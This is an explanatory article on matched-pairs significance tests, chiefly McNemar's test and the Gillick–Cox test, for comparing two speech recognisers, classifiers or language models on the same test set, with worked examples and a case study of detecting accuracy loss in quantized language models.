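# Matched-pairs significance tests for comparing the error rates of two systems on the same test set

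## What does it mean to compare two systems on the same test set?

A matched-pairs significance test is a statistical method for judging whether two systems tested on the same items really differ in their error rates, or whether the gap between their scores could easily have come from the choice of items. The systems may be speech recognisers, image classifiers or language models. Overall scores, such as 90% and 92% correct, do not show which items each system got wrong. A matched-pairs test uses that information, and only the items, or stretches of speech, on which the two systems performed differently count as evidence.

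The problem became pressing in speech recognition in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA was sponsoring several laboratories that built competing recognisers. In the first benchmark test, in March 1987, the research firm BBN and Carnegie Mellon University each ran 100 recorded sentences of about eight words. They used different sentences, and each could score the output with its own software, according to Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. For June 1988, the National Bureau of Standards (soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) chose one set of 300 sentences by 12 speakers and sent out common scoring software. Pallett writes in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the purpose was to compare performance "on identical test material".

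Once researchers all tested their speech recognisers on the same sentences, they could compare two systems sentence by sentence. In *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, Gillick and Cox (1989) proposed McNemar's test for isolated words and a matched-pairs test for connected speech, where errors are not independent of one another. In *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, Marcus (1989) responded with tests that also use the recognisers' confidence in their decisions. By June 1990 NIST was applying both Gillick–Cox tests to DARPA's results.

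### Error rate and word error rate

The error rate of a system is the share of test items it gets wrong. That is simple enough when each item has one answer, as with a multiple-choice question or a picture to label. Transcribed speech is harder to score, because a recogniser can replace a word with another (a substitution), leave a word out (a deletion) or add a word that nobody spoke (an insertion). The word error rate, or WER, counts all three against the length of the correct transcript:

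WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the correct transcript)

The counting starts with an alignment, which sets the recogniser's output against the correct transcript word by word. Here are the first six words of an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take from NIST, with the output of two recognisers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
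| Correct transcript | it | was | the | best | of | times |
| System A | its | – | the | best | of | times |
| System B | it | was | the | best | – | times |

System A has one substitution ("its" for "it") and one deletion ("was"), so its WER on this fragment is 2/6, or 33%. System B has one deletion, so its WER is 1/6, or 17%.

Insertions increase the numerator of the WER but not the denominator, so a WER can exceed 100%. Jurafsky and Martin also give an example in which a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word utterance from a telephone call, for a WER of 76.9%. Four more insertions would have raised it above 100%.

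Scoring software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Under the 1988 rules, a correct word had no penalty, a deletion and an insertion had equal penalties, and a deletion plus an insertion had a higher penalty than one substitution. This search can match words by accident and so miss errors. Pallett reports simulations by Melvyn Hunt in which the bias was tiny for a good recogniser (an estimated insertion rate of 2.46%, against a true rate of 2.54%) but large for a very bad one (73.2%, against 100%).

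The same output also gives an ordinary error rate if whole sentences are the items. DARPA's rules counted a sentence as correct only if every word was right and the recogniser had added none. The two measures can differ widely. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) lists a BBN recogniser with a word error rate of 1.7% and a sentence error rate of 11.3%.

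### Chance in the choice of items

Suppose system A makes 100 errors on 1,000 items and system B makes 80 on the same items. Their error rates are 10% and 8%, an absolute difference of 2 percentage points. If A is the baseline, the relative error reduction is that difference divided by A's error rate, which is 2/10, or 20%.

B did better on those 1,000 items, and no statistical test is needed to establish that. The uncertainty is about whether B will do better on other items of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Significance tests of the kind described here concern generalized accuracy. Miller (2024),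 in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a language model evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A system's true error rate is then the probability that it gets a randomly drawn item wrong.

A second draw of 1,000 items would contain a few more hard ones, or a few less, and A might make 93 errors on it, or 108. This is sampling variation. The standard error gives its typical size. For an error rate p measured on n independent items, the estimate is

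standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The variance of a single right-or-wrong item is p(1 − p). Averaging over n items divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, in the same units as the error rate. For A this is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and for B it is 0.86 points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Small test sets are therefore very noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on 164 questions, with a standard error of about 4 points.

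A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 8.1% to 11.9% for A and 6.3% to 9.7% for B. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers computed many such intervals, with valid assumptions each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that A's true value is between 8.1% and 11.9%.

The two intervals overlap, which is common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, gives the rule of thumb that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise expected from the sample size alone. But each interval describes only one system and doesn't account for A and B being tested on the same items, so the overlap does not settle whether B is better.

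### What a p-value is, and what it is not

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two systems have the same true error rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. In the example, it is the probability that two equally good systems would end up 20 or more errors apart on 1,000 items, normally counting gaps in either direction. A p-value of 0.03 would mean that, if the systems were equally good, about 3 in 100 draws of 1,000 items would produce a gap at least that large.

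To reach a yes-or-no verdict, researchers compare the p-value with a cut-off called the significance level, usually 0.05, and call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is at or below it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the significance level is part of the study's design and should be fixed beforehand, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between two error rates contains roughly all the differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, so if the interval excludes zero, the observed difference is significant at that level.

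A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The most common mistake is to read it that way, taking a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. If someone compares two runs of the same language model, the true error rates are equal. Yet if the answers vary from run to run, a few comparisons in every hundred will still give a p-value of 0.03 or less, and the null hypothesis will be true in every one of them. For the same reason, the p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the result. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, also rejects that reading.

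A p-value does not measure how large or useful an improvement is. A difference of a tenth of a point can be highly significant on a large test set, while a difference of five points may not be significant on a small one. A large p-value is therefore poor evidence that two systems are equally good, because the test set may be too small to tell them apart. In that case a confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large a difference remains plausible.

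Greenland and colleagues also point out that the p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not only on the null hypothesis. One of these assumptions is that nobody chose the comparison because it came out well. If a laboratory tries twenty variants of a system on one test set and reports the p-value of the best, that p-value no longer has its stated meaning.

### Comparing systems and comparing training methods

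When A and B are products of machine learning, the question "Is B better than A?" can be about the two finished systems exactly as they stand or about the methods that produced them. In the second case, A and B are only samples of what each method produces.

Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* lists nine statistical questions about machine learning, and distinguishes comparing classifiers from comparing learning algorithms with an example of each. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into the instrument, so it needs to know which classifier is more accurate. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm, because the filter will keep learning from each user's mail after the sale. The accuracy of any one trained filter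 is only indirect evidence for that choice.

The two questions have different null hypotheses. For finished systems, the hypothesis is that A and B have the same probability of error on a randomly drawn item. For learning algorithms, Dietterich's null hypothesis is that both have the same error rate when averaged over randomly drawn training sets as well as test items. A test of this second hypothesis has to account for more sources of random variation, namely the choice of training data and any randomness inside the algorithm, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. Dietterich concludes that an experimenter has to run each algorithm several times and measure how much the results vary.

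Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, makes the same distinction using terms from experimental design. A fixed factor is one whose particular values interest the experimenter. A random factor is one whose values represent a larger set that the experimenter hopes to generalise over. In a comparison of finished predictors, the predictors are the fixed factor and the test items are the random one. In a comparison of learning algorithms, the training sets are also a random factor. Williams adds a third question, whether one algorithm beats another across many different tasks, for which the tasks are the sample.

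McNemar's test and the Gillick–Cox matched-pairs test assess whether one finished system is better than another on items of a given kind, so they are the right tools for someone choosing between two recognisers or two released language models. Many researchers instead want to conclude that a new training method is better. A single trained model from each method cannot support that conclusion, however large the test set, because more test items reduce the variation that comes from the items but not the variation between training runs (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 2026). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this mistake in its own early claims, which all took the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y", on the untested assumption that a second run of recipe A would score x again.

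### The two-by-two table

For two finished systems and a set of items that each system gets either right or wrong, four outcomes are possible on each item. A two-by-two table counts them. One table that fits the running example, with 100 errors for A and 80 for B, is this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

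The two published error rates give only the row and column totals. The discordant items are those that exactly one system gets right, and here there are 30 + 10 = 40 of them. If *b* is the number that only A gets wrong and *c* is the number that only B gets wrong, A makes *b* − *c* = 30 − 10 = 20 more errors than B, because the items both get wrong add equally to each system's total and cancel in the difference.

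Many other tables have the same totals. Three of them span most of the range:

| Overlap | Only A wrong (*b*) | Only B wrong (*c*) | Both wrong | Both right | Discordant items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 0 | 80 | 900 | 20 |
| Large | 30 | 10 | 70 | 890 | 40 |
| Small | 92 | 72 | 8 | 828 | 164 |

With complete overlap, B corrects 20 of A's errors and makes no new ones. With large overlap, it corrects 30 and introduces 10. With small overlap, the systems share only eight errors, the number to expect if their errors were independent, since 10% of 8% of 1,000 is 8. In every row, A's error rate is 10%, B's is 8% and the relative reduction is 20%, but the 20-error gap is the net result of 20 disagreements with complete overlap and 164 with small overlap.

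In practice, two systems tend to share many of their errors because some items are hard for every system. Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo give an early example, comparing the best-trained recognisers from BBN and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on the June 1990 test. Of 480 sentences, BBN's recogniser got 426 right and Lincoln's got 427. Both were right on 399 and both were wrong on 26; only BBN's was right on 27, and only Lincoln's on 28. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6 sentences rather than 26. They still disagreed on 55 sentences, although their totals differed by only one.

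## Why does pairing help, and how does McNemar's test use it?

When two systems share most of their errors, their error rates rise and fall together. A test set with many hard items raises both rates and one with many easy items lowers both, but the difference between them hardly changes. An unpaired test treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of items, so it counts this shared variation as uncertainty about the difference. A paired test does not, because, as Williams explains, taking the difference between two systems' losses on the same item removes the random variation that comes from some items being harder than others.

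### The variance of a difference

Let X be 1 if system A gets a randomly drawn item wrong and 0 if it gets the item right, and let Y be the same for system B. The average of X is A's true error rate, p_A, and the average of Y is B's, p_B. Write u = X − p_A and v = Y − p_B for the deviations from those averages. A variance is an average squared deviation, so

Var(X − Y) = average of (u − v)² = average of u² + average of v² − 2 × average of uv

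The first two terms are the variances of X and Y. The average of uv is their covariance. It is positive if the two systems tend to fail on the same items, zero if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one system tends to fail where the other succeeds. Averaging over n independent items divides everything by n, as it does for a single error rate:

variance of the observed difference = ( Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y) ) / n

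An unpaired test uses the same formula without the covariance. Miller also gives a version for people who have the two standard errors and the correlation ρ between the systems' item scores:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B )

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case because of an arithmetic error. Miller expects the correlation to be positive for most pairs of language models, even unrelated ones, so pairing gives a "free" reduction in variance.

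When each item is scored right or wrong, the product XY is 1 only if both systems are wrong. The covariance is therefore the share of items in the two-by-two table that both systems get wrong, minus p_A × p_B. In the running example with large overlap, the covariance is 0.070 − 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.062, and the variances are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0900 and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The variance of the difference on a single item is then 0.0900 + 0.0736 − 2 × 0.062 = 0.0396.

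There is a quicker way to the same number. On each item, X − Y is 1 if only A is wrong, −1 if only B is wrong and 0 if the systems agree. Its square is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is just the share of discordant items. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, and dividing by n gives

variance of the observed difference = ( share of discordant items − (difference in error rates)² ) / n

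With 40 discordant items in 1,000 and a difference of 0.02, the top line is 0.040 − 0.0004 = 0.0396, as before.

A z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. The unpaired standard error is √(0.1636 / 1,000), or 1.28 percentage points, so the unpaired z is 2 / 1.28 = 1.56 and the p-value is about 0.12. That result is the same for every possible overlap, because it depends only on the two totals. For the paired z, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero, so the squared difference drops out of the variance and the formula reduces to

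z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

| Overlap | Only A wrong (*b*) | Only B wrong (*c*) | Covariance | Standard error under the null hypothesis | Paired z | Unpaired z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.45 points | 4.47 | 1.56 |
| Large | 30 | 10 | 0.062 | 0.63 points | 3.16 | 1.56 |
| Small | 92 | 72 | 0.000 | 1.28 points | 1.56 | 1.56 |

When the overlap is small, the errors are independent, so pairing neither helps nor hurts. When the overlap is large, pairing halves the standard error. To reach a z of 3.16 with the unpaired test at the same two error rates, an experimenter would need about 4,100 items instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.8 to 3.2 points with pairing, compared with −0.5 to 4.5 points without it.

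Pairing requires both systems' results on each item. If two laboratories publish only their scores and standard errors, a reader can run only the unpaired test. Miller therefore recommends that reports on language models include the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

### A test that required halving the errors

Leaving out the covariance can make the required improvement unreasonably large. The Institute for Signal and Information Processing (2002) at Mississippi State University wanted a rule for deciding when a new front end, the part of a speech recogniser that turns sound into numerical features, had beaten an existing one. The existing front end had a WER of 15.4% on 166 utterances. The institute put this figure into the unpaired formula with n = 166 and lowered the second WER until z passed 2.33, the one-sided cut-off for the 1% level. That happened at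 7.3%, so a new front end would have had to remove more than half of the errors to count as better. Even at the 10% level, it would have had to reach 10.6%, a relative reduction of 31%.

One fault in the institute's derivation is that it ignores pairing. It assumes two experiments of 166 independent trials each, but both front ends would process the same utterances, and a mumbled utterance is likely to be difficult for both.

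The institute also confused two units. The expression p(1 − p)/n is the variance of a proportion of n trials, each either right or wrong. The institute had a good reason to use whole utterances as the trials instead of words. A recogniser uses a language model that predicts each word from the ones before it, so errors in neighbouring words are not independent. But 15.4% is an error rate per word, and the share of utterances that contain an error is usually much higher.

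Using a rate per word with n = 166 assumes that each utterance is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Most faulty transcripts have a few wrong words among many right ones, so the error rate per utterance varies much less than this assumption implies. If every utterance had ten words and errors within an utterance were independent, the variance would be a tenth as large, and the same formula would have required a WER of about 12.6% instead of 7.3%. Errors within an utterance do tend to cluster, so 12.6% is too generous, but the right threshold would lie between 7.3% and 12.6% even before any gain from pairing. Gillick and Cox had published a matched-pairs test for connected speech thirteen years earlier.

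### Tossing a coin for each disagreement

Quinn McNemar published his test in *Psychometrika* in 1947. It applies when each system gets each item either right or wrong, and it uses only the two discordant counts, which are *b* = 30 and *c* = 10 in the large-overlap example.

McNemar's test ignores the other 960 items because they don't affect whether the two error rates are equal. Shared failures add equally to both true error rates, so the rates are equal exactly when "only A fails" and "only B fails" are equally likely. If the null hypothesis is true, each discordant item is therefore like a fair coin toss that decides which system failed. The test checks whether 30 heads and 10 tails would be surprising in 40 tosses.

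The p-value does not depend on the total number of items. Disagreements that split 30 to 10 are equally significant in a test set of 1,000 items and one of 100,000, although the difference in error rates is 2 percentage points in the first and 0.02 in the second. The number of disagreements limits how strong the evidence can be. For the BBN and Lincoln Laboratory recognisers, whose disagreements split 27 to 28, the p-value is 1.

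The tosses must be independent. In connected speech, one misheard word can lead to a second error, and the two errors then count as closer to one toss than two.

There are several ways to turn the counts into a p-value.

**The exact test** adds up the binomial probabilities. The chance of exactly k tails in 40 tosses is C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 40. Summing this from k = 0 to k = 10 gives 0.0011, the one-sided p-value. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives the two-sided p-value, 0.0022. For the complete-overlap example, with 20 heads and no tails, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.000002.

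**The chi-square test** is McNemar's original version, and it is an approximation. The expected count on each side is 20. Squaring each deviation from 20, dividing by 20 and adding gives 10²/20 + 10²/20 = 10. The general formula is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. So the square root of 10, which is 3.16, is the paired z in the table above. The p-value is 0.0016.

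According to Raschka's *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Allen Edwards proposed the **continuity correction** about a year after McNemar's paper. It subtracts one from the absolute difference between the counts before squaring, which adjusts for using the smooth chi-square curve to approximate counts that change in steps. With 40 disagreements, *b* − *c* can be 20 or 22 but not 21, so subtracting one reduces the difference by half a step. The statistic becomes 19²/40 = 9.03 and the p-value rises to 0.0027.

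**The mid-p test** is the exact test, except that it counts only half the probability of the observed result. The chance of exactly 10 tails is 0.0008. The one-sided p-value therefore falls by half of this, and the two-sided p-value, which is twice as large, falls by all of it, to 0.0015.

| Version | Calculation for 30 and 10 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 × probability of 10 or fewer tails in 40 | 0.0022 |
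| Chi-square | 20² / 40 = 10.00 | 0.0016 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 19² / 40 = 9.03 | 0.0027 |
| Mid-p | exact p − probability of exactly 10 tails in 40 | 0.0015 |

The choice makes no practical difference here, but it matters when the p-value is near the cut-off or when there are few disagreements. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05.

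### How often does the test raise a false alarm?

A test at the 0.05 level should find a difference between two equally good systems no more than 5% of the time. Much of the advice in machine learning about which tests meet this standard goes back to Dietterich's simulations, which compared five tests. Two were McNemar's test and the unpaired test for a difference between two proportions. The other three were t-tests on differences in error rate over repeated training runs. The resampled t-test randomly splits the same data into training and test parts many times. The ten-fold cross-validation t-test uses each tenth of the data once as the test set. Dietterich's own "5×2 cv" test splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn.

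In his first set of simulations, Dietterich trained no algorithms and instead gave each item in an artificial population one probability that algorithm A would misclassify it and another for algorithm B. A's probability was lower on half of the population, and B's was lower by the same amount on the other half, so the overall error rates were equal. He then drew many data sets from this population, applied each test to them and counted how often it found a difference.

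For a second set, Dietterich used two real algorithms, the decision-tree program C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. He used three classification tasks, including letter recognition and diabetes diagnosis. The algorithms' error rates differed on every task, so he made the better one worse each time until the rates matched. He did this by distorting the measure of similarity in the nearest-neighbour classifier or adding random mistakes to C4.5.

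| Test | False alarms, artificial population | False alarms, real algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's | within 5% | within 5% |
| Difference of proportions (unpaired) | above 5% | within 5% |
| Resampled t | far above 5% | not tried |
| Ten-fold cross-validated t | within 5% | up to about twice the target |
| 5×2 cv | within 5% | within 5% |

The false alarm rate for McNemar's test never went above the target. The resampled t-test did so badly on the artificial population that Dietterich dropped it, and its false alarms became more frequent as he increased the number of random splits.

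Ignoring the pairing made the unpaired test too cautious in the running example, but not cautious enough in the artificial population. There, the items that were easier for A were harder for B, so the covariance was negative. Subtracting a negative covariance makes the true variance larger than the sum of the two separate variances. The unpaired test uses that sum, so its standard error is too small. Dietterich did not see this with the real algorithms. He suspected that most algorithms make their errors near the boundary between classes, and therefore on mostly the same items. Even so, he saw no justification for ever using the unpaired test on a shared test set. His correction replaces the standard error with one based on the disagreements, which turns the unpaired test into McNemar's test.

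Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, and the 5×2 cv test for those that can be run ten times. The 5×2 cv test was slightly more powerful and also measured variation from the choice of training data, which McNemar's test ignores. None of the tests with acceptable false-alarm rates was very sensitive on data sets of this size. On letter recognition, they detected a true difference of about ten percentage points only about a third of the time. Dietterich called his conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three data sets.

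Dietterich used the version of McNemar's test with the continuity correction, which Williams also gives as the standard formula. Later work found this version far more conservative than a 5% test should be, so Dietterich's design makes the test look both less prone to false positives and less able to detect real differences than it has to be.

### Which version is best?

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions by exact calculation rather than simulation. For a given number of pairs, they listed every possible table and added up the probabilities of those that were significant at the 5% level. They did this for 9,595 scenarios in which the null hypothesis was true, with 10 to 100 pairs, success rates from 0 to 100%, and five degrees of association between the two outcomes. They also included an exact unconditional test,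 which is much more complicated to compute but uses the agreements as well, because it covers every table with the same total number of pairs.

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | none | 50 |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none | 49 |
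| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | none | 43 |

The last column gives averages over 15 combinations of the other settings, for a true difference of 25 percentage points. An experimenter using the exact test or the continuity correction needs six to eight more pairs than with the other versions, or roughly a sixth more, to have the same chance of finding a real difference.

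One of the paper's medical examples shows why the exact test is cautious. Doctors tested 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The result changed for eight of them, getting worse for seven and better for one. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p-value is 0.039. With eight changed results, the only possible exact p-values are 0.008, 0.070, 0.289, 0.727 and 1, so a p-value of 0.05 or less requires a split of 8 to 0. If changes in either direction are equally likely, that split happens only 0.8% of the time, so a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually has a rate of 0.8%.

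The mid-p test also counts a 7–1 split as significant, so its false-alarm rate is 7% among samples with exactly eight disagreements. But the number of disagreements varies by chance from sample to sample, and the false-alarm rate varies with it. Averaged over all samples, the rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test has no theorem guaranteeing that this will always hold.

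In the second example, the problem remains despite the 161 patients, because only 22 of them changed status after the treatment, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. The chi-square p-value is 0.033, the mid-p-value is 0.035 and the exact p-value is 0.053. Two similar language models can easily have just as few disagreements on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p or the exact unconditional test in any situation, and the plain chi-square test if small but frequent violations of the 5% level are acceptable. They advise against reporting the ordinary exact test or the continuity correction. That seems too strict for the exact test, because an experimenter may reasonably accept some loss of power in return for a guarantee that the false-alarm rate won't exceed 5%. The loss also shrinks as the number of disagreements grows. In their study, the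 exact test's average false-alarm rate rose from 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer to 2.6% with 65 or more. The grid of scenarios gave a lot of weight to success rates near 0 or 100%, where disagreements are rare, so Fagerland and colleagues expect false-alarm rates in typical studies to be closer to 5%. The continuity correction is harder to justify, because it only approximates the exact test, which a computer can calculate instantly.

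### Detecting damage to a compressed language model

Pairing helps most when the two systems are nearly the same, as with a language model and a compressed copy of it. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided exact McNemar test to check whether the copy had become less accurate. If the original alone is right on *b* items and the copy alone is right on *c*, the p-value is the probability of *b* or more heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. A one-sided test is legitimate because they set out to look only for losses of accuracy.

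In a typical case, each model might be right about half the time, and the two might disagree on 10% of items. The unpaired variance of the difference in error rates is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, divided by the number of items. The paired variance is 0.1, divided by the same number. Ignoring the pairing therefore makes the standard error too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and several altered versions of it on 25,282 test items from six benchmarks. These are some of the results, with the six benchmarks pooled:

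| Version | Only the original right | Only the altered version right | Share of items that changed | Fall in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 points | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

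The first row may be surprising, because the model was set to give its most probable answer every time. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps, which varies with the hardware and how the software groups requests. These small differences can change the answer. For each of four changes that in theory should have made no difference, such as switching to another type of chip, between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. None of the four changes produced a significant result.

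The two 8-bit versions show why the split between changes for the better and for the worse matters more than the total number of changes. Both versions changed the outcome on about 9% of items. With FP8, the changes went equally in both directions, so there is no sign of a loss. With KV-FP8, 199 more of the 2,283 changes were for the worse than for the better, which gives a z-score of 4.2 in McNemar's test. The unpaired test on the same two accuracies gives a z-score of only 1.8.

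The claim in the paper's abstract that the method can confidently detect a fall of 0.3% has weaker support. It is based on a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, where KV-FP8 lowered accuracy by 0.29 points on 20,282 items. The counts were 453 and 395, which give a one-sided p-value of 0.025 and a two-sided one of 0.050. Kübler and colleagues also combined the benchmarks in two other ways, which gave p-values of 0.046 and 0.076 for this model. They counted a model as worse if any of the three p-values was below 0.05, which could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. With thirteen compressed versions tested, one result of this strength could well be luck, but the 0.79-point fall in the smaller model is not open to the same doubt.

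Kübler and colleagues also tried to save money by not running items on which the models agree, since these contribute nothing to the test. They had the original 8B model answer the 12,032 questions of one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, ten times with some randomness added. It was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions kept 1,662 of the 1,864 disagreements between the original and the KV-FP8 version, at little more than half the cost.

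The number of items such a comparison needs depends on how often the two models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates this number from measured rates of disagreement, and its figures differ from those based on the unpaired variance by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. The paper also warns against treating a non-significant result as proof that compression did no harm. The FP8 version, for example, has a p-value of 0.60, but the standard error of its change in accuracy is 0.19 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 0.3. That loss is as large as the one Kübler and colleagues reported for the 70B model.

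## How does the Gillick–Cox matched-pairs test work?

The matched-pairs test that Gillick and Cox proposed for connected speech compares the number of errors each system makes in short stretches of the transcript. It uses stretches because single words don't meet the assumptions of McNemar's test, which are that a system gets each item either right or wrong and that disagreements between the systems are independent. A word that a recogniser inserts has no counterpart in the correct transcript, so it doesn't fit in McNemar's two-by-two table. A more serious problem is that one wrong word makes its neighbours more likely to be wrong, so the disagreements aren't independent.

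### Errors come in runs

The telephone utterance with a WER of 76.9% is a good example. In the alignment that Jurafsky and Martin print, the recogniser went wrong in four places:

| Spoken | Recognised | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| um | got it to | 3 |
| phone is | fullest | 2 |
| left the | love to | 2 |
| phone upstairs | form of stores | 3 |

All ten errors occur in runs of two or more, with only one correct word between each run and the next. Errors cluster partly because a recogniser has to find where words begin and end as well as identify them. Here, recognising "phone upstairs" as "form of stores" produced two substitutions and an insertion. The language model can cause further errors, because "of" is a likely word after "form".

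Suppose two recognisers disagree on 40 words, with only A wrong on 30 of them and only B wrong on 10. McNemar's test, applied word by word, counts 40 coin tosses. If the errors come in runs, there are really fewer:

| Length of each run | Runs where only A is wrong | Runs where only B is wrong | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 30 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.0016 |
| 2 words | 15 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
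| 5 words | 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.16 |

Every row has the same word counts and the same difference in WER, so a test run on individual words would give the first row's p-value every time. If errors always came in pairs, its z-score would be too large by a factor of √2, and it would raise false alarms about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

One solution is to use whole sentences as the items, since a sentence is either entirely right or not, and errors rarely spread from one sentence to the next. NIST applied McNemar's test this way. The drawback is that the number of errors in a sentence doesn't count, so if A makes six errors in a sentence and B makes one, both are marked wrong and the sentence doesn't affect the result.

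The loss of information can change whether a difference is found to be significant. In the June 1990 benchmark, Pallett and colleagues compared recognisers that had to handle any speaker and had no grammar to restrict the word order. McNemar's test on sentences showed no significant differences between them, but the matched-pairs test showed a significant difference for Carnegie Mellon's recogniser.

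### From two transcripts to one number

The test uses the same alignments that produce the WER, but differences in spelling and formatting have to be removed first. Jurafsky and Martin list some common rules for this, such as treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same and writing out numbers and sums of money. If the correct transcript has "one hundred dollars" and a recogniser writes "$100", the alignment contains one substitution and two deletions, even though the recogniser recognised every word correctly. A system that formats every price this way could lose the comparison by a highly significant margin because of formatting alone.

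The next step is to cut the transcript into segments. A segment begins and ends at words that both systems got right, or at the beginning or end of an utterance. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with NIST's example from *A Tale of Two Cities*, whose first six words appeared earlier. The full fragment has 14 words and four segments:

| Segment | Correct transcript | System A | System B | Errors by A | Errors by B | Difference Z |
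|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | it was | its | it was | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| II | of | of | – | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| III | was the worst | is the worst | won the test | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| IV | – | or | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The words between the segments are "the best", "times it" and "of times". Both systems got all of these right.

Each gap between segments is two words long because the trigram language model, which was standard in speech recognition for many years, predicts each word from the two words before it. After only one correct word, the earlier mistake is still one of the two words the model uses. Segment III therefore continues through "the", even though both systems got that word right. After two correct words, the model's next prediction is the same as if the mistake had never happened. All ten errors in the telephone utterance belong to one segment because there are never two correct words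 in a row between them.

The test then uses only the differences. If N_A is the number of errors that system A makes in a segment and N_B is the number that B makes, then Z = N_A − N_B. For n segments, the calculation is

mean of Z = (sum of the Z values) / n

variance of Z = (sum of the squared deviations from the mean) / (n − 1)

W = mean of Z / (standard deviation of Z / √n)

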